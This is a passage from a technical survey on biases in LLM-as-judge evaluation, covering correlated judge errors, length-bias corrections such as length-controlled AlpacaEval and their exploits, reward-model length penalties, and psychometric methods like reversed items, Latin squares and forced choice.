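$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right]$$

If the errors are independent, the variance of the average of *k* judgments is $\sigma^2/k$, which shrinks toward zero as *k* grows. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho > 0$, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead. The *k* judgments then reduce variance only as much as $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent ones would, and this number never exceeds $1/\rho$.

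Averaging over paraphrases reduces a judge's error more than averaging over repeats of one prompt. Suppose the error on an answer has three independent parts: an error in assessing the answer itself, with variance 0.5, an effect of the prompt's wording, with variance 0.3, and random sampling, with variance 0.2. Repeating one prompt five times reduces only the sampling part, so the total variance falls from 1 to 0.84. Using five prompts with unrelated wording effects also reduces the wording part, and the total falls to 0.60. No number of prompts can bring it below 0.5, because the error in assessing the answer is the same in every call. Very similar prompts share part of the wording effect, so averaging over them is closer to repeating one prompt.

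Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured these correlations for repeated samples from one prompt. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured them for panels of different judges. The last column follows from the formula.

| Panel | Votes | Error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
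|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, repeated samples | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, repeated samples | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, each with two prompt styles | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The equivalent number of votes describes variance and doesn't directly predict a majority's accuracy, but majority voting also improved accuracy only slightly. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

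Varying the prompt style didn't reliably make judges' errors more independent. In the panel of five open models, each model judged once by comparing the answers directly and once by scoring them first. On RewardBench, two judges with the same style shared no more errors than two with different styles. These styles differ more than paraphrases do, so paraphrasing is unlikely to make different judges' errors much more independent.

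Asking for several estimates in one reply takes less compute than making several calls, but the estimates are even less independent. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five probabilities with weights and took the weighted average. In one example, a model gave a 2% chance that an avid birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The model appears to have spread its estimates around the answer it would have given anyway.

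Of the study's 45 preregistered tests, 11 found a confirmed effect, the largest of which raised error by about 10 percentage points. In a later experiment, asking the model for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed those measures by less than 0.1 point, so the added error came from the request for weights rather than the arithmetic.

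### Agreement is not correctness

A judge that makes the same mistake under every wording agrees perfectly with itself. In the coherence test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet gave the same score under both wordings for 83% of summaries. It matched the experts' score for only 45%, the best result among the 25 judges. Always answering "4" would have matched 35%.

Panels of different models can also agree on the wrong answer. Kohli had nine judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority choice of 100 people as the correct label. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

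Unanimity may be even weaker evidence on open-ended questions. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis of chatbot comparisons in which the human voter agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time. One voter is an imperfect standard, but the result suggests that the judges share preferences that many users don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) concludes that when similar judges differ from people in the same way, averaging more of them only brings the result closer to the judges' shared view.

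To find these errors, an evaluator needs some labels from outside the panel. Hossain and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to measure which errors the judges share, then choose between majority voting and rules that discount correlated votes. On each of eight factuality datasets, this procedure selected plain majority voting. An evaluator can thus use trusted labels to find shared errors even when no voting rule corrects them.

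## Correcting for answer length

Swapping the order of two answers leaves their text unchanged, but a 400-word answer and a 100-word answer can't swap lengths without being rewritten. Longer answers also often contain more useful content, so a correction that removes their entire advantage can make the verdict worse.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested how the length of an answer affects a judge's preference. They had GPT-4 answer the same instructions in several styles, and a GPT-4 judge compared each version with GPT-4's ordinary answer. The ordinary answer pasted three times in a row won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost more often than they won. Answers that covered every relevant aspect won more than half the time, and brief ones won less than half. This judge seems to have responded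 more to the information in long answers than to their length.

Hu and colleagues split quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which grows with length. They measure information mass by the entropy of the text, roughly how varied it is, but a varied text can still contain information readers didn't ask for. We can't tell from comparisons alone how much of a judge's preference for long answers is deserved, so every correction requires an assumption about how much is.

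### Rescaling, balancing and rewriting

The simplest correction divides a score by a function of length. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tests this on models that answer questions about images, dividing the logarithm of each option's probability by the option's length raised to a power. The correction shifted the models' preference toward short options, so accuracy rose on questions where the correct option was shorter and fell where it was longer. The average change in accuracy was small or negative.

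Dividing each model's win rate by its relative answer length can also produce win rates that don't add up to 100%. If model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons and writes answers 1.2 times as long, A's adjusted win rate is 60 / 1.2 = 50% and B's is 40 × 1.2 = 48%, for a total of 98%.

To balance for length, the evaluator computes one win rate for the cases where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and another for the cases where it is shorter, then averages the two. If a model wins 60% of 700 comparisons in which its answer is longer and 30% of 105 in which it is shorter, its raw win rate is 56% and its balanced win rate is 45%. The method needs plenty of cases in both groups, because if the model had written only five shorter answers, those five would count as much as the other 800.

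Evaluators can also rewrite one of the two answers to bring their lengths closer. In AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' version of this method, GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range. The match is rough, since a 20-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word reference.

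The researchers used AdapAlpaca to check how much of the benefit of preference training comes from longer answers. They compared models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With the usual reference answers, DPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.7 percentage points and that of a 70-billion-parameter version by 8.3. With length-matched reference answers, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained.

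Rewriting assumes that an answer can be equally good at any length, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail. If a model gives a rambling 900-word answer to a simple question, that answer is compared with a reference that GPT-4 had to stretch to a similar length. The rambling answer may then win, even though it would lose to a good short one.

### The regression in length-controlled AlpacaEval

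*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects the win rate statistically, without changing the answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions that compares a model with a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the two answers, shown in random order. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

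They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, it is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(m \text{ beats } b) = \underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

The model term is the difference in general strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

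In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. An answer longer than the baseline's by $s$ gets 0.76 of the maximum effect, and one longer by $2s$ gets 0.96.

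In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much that difficulty affects this model's chances. For example, the baseline may be unusually good at coding. Without this term, such differences would add noise to the regression and make the other estimates less precise.

The method first estimates $\gamma_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together. It then fits the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of existing ones.

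To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all *N* instructions:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\theta_m-\theta_b)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x]}}$$

Suppose that on one instruction the model term is −0.5, the instruction term is 0.1, $\phi$ is 1 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The logit is −0.5 + 0.76 + 0.1 = 0.36, so the regression predicts a 59% chance that the model wins. Without the length term, the logit is −0.4 and the predicted chance is 40%.

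Swapping the model and the baseline changes the sign of every term. The two differences change sign directly, and the length term does because tanh(−*u*) = −tanh(*u*). In the example, the logit becomes −0.36, so the baseline wins with a probability of 41%, and the two probabilities add up to 100%. A model compared with itself has a logit of zero and wins 50% of the time. All of this still holds without the length term, because the remaining terms still change sign.

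An order swap does not remove the length effect, just as it did not remove the style bias in the earlier two-answer example, but the regression can estimate and remove it. The regression can do the same for any other feature an evaluator can measure, such as the number of lists. Chatbot Arena's style control works in a similar way.

### What the correction achieved

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily length could change the score by telling six models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The uncorrected win rate of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, ranged from 22.9% with concise answers to 64.3% with detailed ones. Correcting for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

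The improvement was smaller for weaker models. Claude 2.1's win-rate range narrowed from 9.2–24.4% to 18.2–30.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's widened slightly in percentage points, from 7.4–12.8% to 15.8–22.0%. The researchers' summary measure divides the spread by the model's average win rate, so part of the improvement comes from the correction raising that average. On the logit scale, though, GPT-3.5 Turbo's range shrank from about 0.61 to 0.41.

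The correction also changed the order of the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. An open model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped below Claude 3 Opus.

In 2024, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers of anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. But the comparison covered only 38 models, and the gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The voters may also prefer long answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the length effect is gone.

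Hu and colleagues directly compared the corrected win rates with human preferences. They prompted GPT-4 in three ways, asking for concise answers, detailed answers, or answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won.

| Answers | Humans, usual reference | Judge, usual reference | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
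|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

They conclude that length control is unreliable because its results differ from human preferences by 7 to 24 points in the first human column. That comparison is unfair because the humans in that column saw answers of different lengths, while length control estimates preferences at equal length. Its results differ by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points from the preferences of humans who saw length-matched references.

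The last error is still serious. People ranked the detailed, relevant and logical answers highest in both settings, but length control ranked them below answers that were only detailed. It may have removed credit for better content along with credit for length, because the regression attributes anything correlated with length to the length term.

The humans chose the concise answers even less often than the judge did, so an evaluator trying to predict user preferences may not want to remove the whole effect of length.

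### Truncated answers, chosen lengths and missing cases

A developer who knows the formula can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. In the resulting data, the model loses when its answers are short and wins when they are about as long as the baseline's, so the regression predicts that it would nearly always win at equal length. The attack lowered the ordinary win rate to 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%.

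The designers responded by regularizing the length coefficient, adding a penalty for large values of $\phi$ when fitting the regression. The regression then attributes poor results to low model strength first and uses length to explain only the remainder. This lowered the win rate under attack to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models that did not use the attack. The attacked model still scores more than three times its uncorrected rate, so the penalty only partly counters the attack.

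The researchers ran the same tests on the two simpler corrections. "Sensitivity" measures how much the score changes between concise, standard and detailed prompts, and the last column shows how many points truncation adds.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to length prompts | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
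| Balancing longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

Balancing does worst under attack because the few good, long answers form one of its two groups and count for half the score. Dividing resists truncation better than the regression does, but the result is no longer a proper win rate.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that a developer can change the length-controlled win rate without such a crude trick. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as they varied the limit. At the best length, this small model scored about as well as Mistral Medium. Some of that variation may be legitimate, because a different word limit produces different content, and some lengths suit the questions better. But a reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether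 a model scored higher because it is better or because its developer chose a better length.

More fundamentally, the researchers object that many questions have no right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and on what device. Dubois and colleagues list as a related limitation that their method assumes one wants to compare answers as if they had the same length.

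*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes putting a word limit in the prompt. For each AlpacaEval instruction, the limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer is also the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically.

A length limit makes clear how long the user wants the answer to be, but one version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49% of the time, so the score measures compliance with the limit as well as quality. The baseline is also always exactly at the limit, so no valid answer can be longer, and a judge biased toward long answers will still favor the baseline.

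The regression also requires a model's answers to vary in length. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there is no data on how good they would be at equal length. This violates the condition statisticians call positivity, so the corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

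If a model's answers are on average 2,000 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 500, the length term is $\phi$ × tanh(4), or 0.999$\phi$, for a typical answer and 0.995$\phi$ for one that is only 1,500 characters longer. The term is practically constant, so the regression can't distinguish it from the model's strength. The penalty on $\phi$ then probably pushes most of the length effect into the model term, where the correction doesn't remove it. The penalty, which is meant to guard against models that cut their answers short, may therefore favor models whose answers are always long.

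D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened to one of their own models, which they had trained on a stronger model's answers. After the training, its answers averaged 1,883 more characters, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points. Its best gains on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, were 2.5 and 5.1 points. Another of their models gained 7.7 and 6.0 points on those versions, but only 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate. This is weak evidence, because MixEval-Hard and the win rate measure different things. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting such a model for shorter answers, which would supply the missing cases.

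### Reward models that penalize long answers

Developers have also tried to remove length bias from reward models, and some of the resulting models now favor shorter answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words) that rewrote the concise one with more explanation.

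The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The last column gives the results for the verbose answers after the researchers' own correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
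| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |

The oldest model has the classic bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when they are about equally long, and it does well on verbose answers only because the correct one happens to be longer. The four newer models favor shorter answers. The AllenAI model is right 81% of the time with concise answers but only 56% with verbose ones. A 477-word solution to a simple problem may well deserve a lower score than a concise solution, but it shouldn't score below a wrong answer.

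Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that the developers curated to remove the preference for verbosity. This is plausible, but the study tested finished models and didn't compare the same model trained with and without the curation.

They average the reward model's internal activations over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, take the difference as a "length direction", and remove that direction before the model computes its score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models, which also suggests that the rewriting had not simply introduced mistakes. It removed DeBERTa's length preference but left the model choosing at roughly chance level. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

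Correlating scores with length, a common check, would have missed the problem. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores correlated positively with length (0.27), even though the model penalized verbose answers in the math test. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that the model favors long answers and might have added a length penalty on top of the model's own.

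The correlation is also a poor measure of whether a correction succeeded. Many corrections fit a straight line to the relation between length and reward, then subtract it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this always brings the measured dependence on length to zero on the data used for the fit. They prove that success and overcorrection can look identical on a fixed set of test cases.

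Length bias can also be nonlinear, so *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose a reward model gives a length bonus that grows to 1 point at 300 words and then stays flat. A penalty of 1 point per 300 words exactly cancels the bonus for a 300-word answer, but a 900-word answer loses 3 points to offset a bonus of 1, so its score ends up 2 points too low.

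### Long translations and errors per word

Automatic translation metrics were biased against long texts even when nobody had tried to correct for length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took professional translations that they considered free of errors and scored the first segment (one or two sentences) of each document, then the first two segments, and so on up to five. All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the single segments in all ten language pairs. For MetricX-24, a metric trained on human error ratings, the drop was 4 to 8 points out of 100, as much as one or two minor errors would cause. Longer texts have more room for small flaws that the translators missed, but the researchers consider the drops too large to be explained by such flaws.

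They traced MetricX's bias to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors, so the metric had learned to predict errors in long texts. They then trained a version to predict errors per unit of length and multiplied its predictions by the length. This reduced the bias in passages of more than three segments, and accuracy on standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original's.

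Normalizing by length makes more sense for human translation scores than for win rates. Raters score a translation by adding up penalties for its errors, so the total grows with the text, while the number of errors per word need not. A preference between two chatbot answers isn't such a sum, and there is no principled basis for choosing which function of length to divide it by.

Zhang and colleagues also compared shorter and longer translations of the same source text, using 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. MetricX preferred the shorter version in 56% of cases when translating from English and 52% when translating into it. A judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer version in 59% and 58% of cases, respectively. In the first experiment, however, a judge based on the related Gemini 2.5 Pro gave longer passages lower scores. A judge can apparently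 score a text lower for containing more material and still prefer the longer of two texts with the same meaning. A single length coefficient can't correct both effects because they have opposite signs.

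## Balanced questionnaires in psychometrics and survey research

People who fill in questionnaires are also judging, usually themselves. Psychologists and survey researchers have tried for decades to balance out respondents' biases, and have also studied how people respond when they benefit from a high score.

### How balanced items cancel acquiescence

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect in people. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, in which people automatically accept a statement as they read it and only then consider whether to reject it. The second step takes effort, so unmotivated respondents may skip it.

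Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write an answer as

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ is the person's level of the trait, $b$ is their tendency to agree and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The direction $k$ is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one.

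Suppose a person's true level of tension is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they agree by 0.5 points too much. They give "I am often tense" a 4.5. Without this bias, they would give "I am usually relaxed" a 2, but they give it a 2.5, which becomes 3.5 when the researcher flips the scale. The average of 4.5 and 3.5 is 4, the true level.

Before flipping, the two answers average 3.5, and the 0.5 above the midpoint reflects the tendency to agree. This is the same split as in an order swap, with acquiescence in place of position bias.

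With three ordinary items and one reversed item, half the bias would remain and the score would be 4.25. With only ordinary items, the score would be 4.5, and nobody could use it to distinguish this person from a tenser one who doesn't agree too readily.

The cancellation is complete only if acquiescence raises answers by the same amount on both kinds of item. If the excess is 0.5 on ordinary items and 0.2 on reversed ones, the score stays 0.15 too high. To measure acquiescence, the researcher also needs items with equal loadings, meaning that the trait affects answers to them equally strongly. Suppose the trait affects answers to reversed items only 60% as strongly. A person with a true level of 4 and no acquiescence then answers 4 and 2.4, and the average of 3.2 wrongly suggests a tendency to agree. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls the assumptions behind complete cancellation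 improbable but still recommends balanced items, because they give at least a rough measure of acquiescence.

Even when acquiescence cancels in the total score, it remains in the answers to single items and distorts the correlations between them. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* reports that Brazilian students had almost no acquiescence on average (a mean of 2.95 on a scale centered on 3), but that individual students varied (a standard deviation of 0.37). Without correcting for acquiescence, the researchers couldn't recover one of the broad skills the questionnaire was meant to measure. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that the developers also had to include acquiescence in their statistical model of the items, even though the personality questionnaire's scales were balanced.

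Researchers can also forget to flip the answers to reversed items when scoring. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) revised the scoring of their earlier audit of LLMs as survey respondents to flip the models' answers to 13 reversed items out of 68, and the model ranking changed.

### What reversed items cost

Some respondents overlook a "not" or don't notice that a statement has changed direction. Suppose someone with a true level of 4 reads "I am usually relaxed" as another statement about tension and answers 4. After flipping, this counts as 2, which averages to 3 with a correct answer of 4. Someone with a true level of 2 who makes the same mistake also ends up at 3. Misread items therefore pull scores toward the middle, an error that can't arise when all items point the same way.

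*Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study in which misunderstanding rates for negatively worded items reached 53% among pupils in grades 3 to 5.

van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, examined the answers of 700 patients with bowel disease to a fatigue questionnaire with ten items about fatigue and ten about fitness. If respondents read carefully, "I feel tired" and "I am rested" should be more closely related than two items that point the same way but cover slightly different content. In fact, the average correlation was 0.63 for the opposites and 0.65 for the items in the same direction. Answers to the opposites were also far apart slightly more often, in 5.4% of cases against 5.0%.

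van Sonderen and colleagues blame inattention and confusion, and recommend using ten items that all point the same way. But acquiescence could produce the same pattern, because it raises correlations between items in the same direction and lowers those between opposites. Reversed items clearly don't stop people from agreeing too much, but the study didn't test whether the excess cancels in the total. A questionnaire without reversed items avoids the confusion and leaves all of the acquiescence in the score.

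Reversed items can also produce a method factor, a pattern in the answers that comes from the wording instead of the trait. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* describes a 40-item questionnaire on bad habits of thinking whose items split almost perfectly into positively and negatively keyed groups. The positively keyed items correlated with conspiracist thinking at 0.64 and the negatively keyed ones at 0.22. If agreeing also raised scores on the conspiracy questions, acquiescence may have inflated the larger correlation.

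*Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for developers, recommends using reversed items sparingly and warns especially against reversing an item by simply inserting "not". *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* points out that leaving out reversed items only hides the question of whether a scale's items measure one trait or two.

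### The order of options and questions

*An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) describes an experiment in the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Interviewers showed respondents a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked them to choose the three most desirable. The card listed the qualities in the standard order for 905 people and in reverse order for 446.

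| Quality | Place in standard order | Chosen in standard order | Chosen in reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is considerate | 11 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Good manners fell from fifth to eleventh place in popularity. Krosnick and Alwin explain this by satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. A person who satisfices tends to choose acceptable qualities near the top of the card. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, Krosnick and Alwin expect respondents to favor the last ones instead, because they have the most time to think about them.

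The survey didn't assign the orders completely at random, and people who saw the standard order had more education. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller, since the order mattered more to people with less education and smaller vocabularies. The order may also have affected comparisons between groups. The correlation between income and valuing conformity in children was −0.27 in the standard order and −0.46 in the reversed one, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

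Averaging the two orders wouldn't fully correct the popularity of each quality, because only the first three places on the card gave a clear advantage. The three qualities at each end of the list get that advantage in one of the two orders, while the seven in the middle never do. Averaging an order with its reverse cancels a position effect only if the effect changes by equal steps down the list.

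A Latin square solves this problem. It is a set of orders in which every item appears exactly once in every position, such as the cyclic shifts ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The researcher gives each order to an equal share of respondents. Each respondent's answers remain distorted, though, as Krosnick and Alwin note about random orders. Researchers who survey LLMs use similar methods. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that flipping the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers flipped it for half of the samples.

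Balancing positions doesn't remove carryover, the effect of one question on the answer to the next. Suppose question A puts people in a good mood and raises their next rating by 0.4. In the square above, B directly follows A in three of the four orders, so B's average rises by 0.3 and the averages for C and D don't change. The alternative set of four orders given earlier for multiple-choice options is also a Latin square, but in it every item directly follows every other item once, so B, C and D each rise by only 0.1.

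The statistician E. J. Williams published a general method for building such squares in 1949. For an even number *n* of items, the first order is 1, 2, *n*, 3, *n* − 1 and so on. Each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous order, with *n* becoming 1. For an odd number, the standard method also uses the reverse of each order, so the 13 qualities would need 26 of the roughly 6.2 billion possible orders.

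Carryover still leaves a small error in the averages, because no question follows itself. In the example, A's average gains nothing, so it ends up 0.1 too low compared with the others. Researchers can estimate the carryover and subtract it if it depends only on the preceding question. If A instead changes people's mood for the rest of the survey, the averages for B, C and D each gain 0.2 and A's still gains nothing. Only the answers to whichever question came first are certain to be free of carryover within the survey.

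### Forced choice against faking

Reversed items don't cancel self-flattery. Suppose a job applicant's true conscientiousness is 3.5 on a 1-to-5 scale and they want to appear half a point better. They rate "I finish what I start" at 4 and "I often leave things unfinished" at 2. The second answer becomes 4 after flipping, so the balanced score is 4, which is still half a point too high. The exaggeration remains because the applicant responds to what each statement means, much as a judge's style bias remains after an order swap because it depends on the answer's style and not its position.

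Forced-choice questionnaires instead ask people to choose between statements that sound equally good, such as "I check details carefully" and "I put people at ease". A person's inclination to pick a statement depends partly on whether it is true of them and partly on how good it sounds. The choice depends on the difference between their inclinations to pick each statement, so desirability cancels out if it is equal for both. The statements need to be equally desirable in the setting where the questionnaire is used. An applicant for an accounting job, for example, can guess that checking details matters more there than putting people at ease.

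The subtraction also removes real information, because someone who has both qualities may choose the same statement as someone who has neither. In the strictest version, called ipsative, everyone's scores add up to the same total, so a higher score on one trait requires a lower score on another. Quasi-ipsative questionnaires loosen this constraint, and some statistical models can use forced-choice answers to estimate scores that are comparable across people.

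Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, combined studies that used matched forced-choice and rating-scale questionnaires to measure how much forced choice reduces faking. Faking raised scores by 0.75 standard deviations on rating scales and by 0.41 with forced choice. For traits that were desirable in the situation, which respondents had the most reason to fake, the increases were 0.99 and 0.61. Forced choice therefore left about 55% of the inflation overall and about 62% on the desirable traits.

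Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found an average increase of only 0.06 with forced choice, although the increase was larger for job-relevant traits. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, object that one study with more than 120,000 people dominated this result. The supposedly honest group in that study probably also believed its answers counted for selection, so both groups had a reason to fake.

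Martínez and Salgado also collected results from real applicants. The table shows how many standard deviations higher applicants scored than non-applicants.

| Trait | Rating scales | Quasi-ipsative forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Forced choice nearly eliminated the inflation on four traits but barely reduced it on conscientiousness, which is the best personality predictor of job performance and an obvious trait for applicants to exaggerate. We would expect this if applicants exploit the desirability differences that remain after matching. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two columns come from different studies and applicants may really differ from other people. With ipsative questionnaires, the increase in conscientiousness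 was only 0.15, but this figure comes from just 912 people.

When experimenters told people to fake on ipsative questionnaires, conscientiousness scores rose by 1.08 standard deviations and extraversion scores by 0.87, while agreeableness scores fell by 0.49. These results come from only 366 people, but they suggest that fakers accept a lower score on one trait to gain on others, which a format with a fixed total can't prevent.

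Faking also affects how well the tests predict outcomes such as job performance. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* that personality tests predicted less well when jobs were at stake. Speer and colleagues found that forced-choice scores predicted better than ratings when people faked, and about equally well overall. So forced choice seems worth using with applicants, even though it leaves much of the score inflation in place.

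Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, ran a similar test on nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 50 invented personalities and had it answer as each one, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. When the models answered with ratings, their scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. Only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant when the models made forced choices between statements matched for desirability.

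The models' answers reflected the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately with forced choice, perhaps partly because that version collected 30 answers instead of 60. The researchers had matched the statements for general desirability and told the models to make a generally good impression. The matched statements might differ more in how desirable they are for a particular job, which would make it easier for a model to fake suitability for that job.

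### Bias that all items share

Test developers also look for differential item functioning, in which people from different groups answer an item differently even though they have the same level of the trait. For example, men and women who are equally sad may answer a question about crying differently. Since developers can't observe the trait directly, they usually compare people from the two groups who have the same total score.

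Suppose group B scores 0.5 higher than group A on three items and 1.0 higher on a fourth. The developer may conclude that group B is 0.5 higher on the trait and that the fourth item adds 0.5 of bias. But the scores would be the same if the groups were equal on the trait and the four items had biases of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

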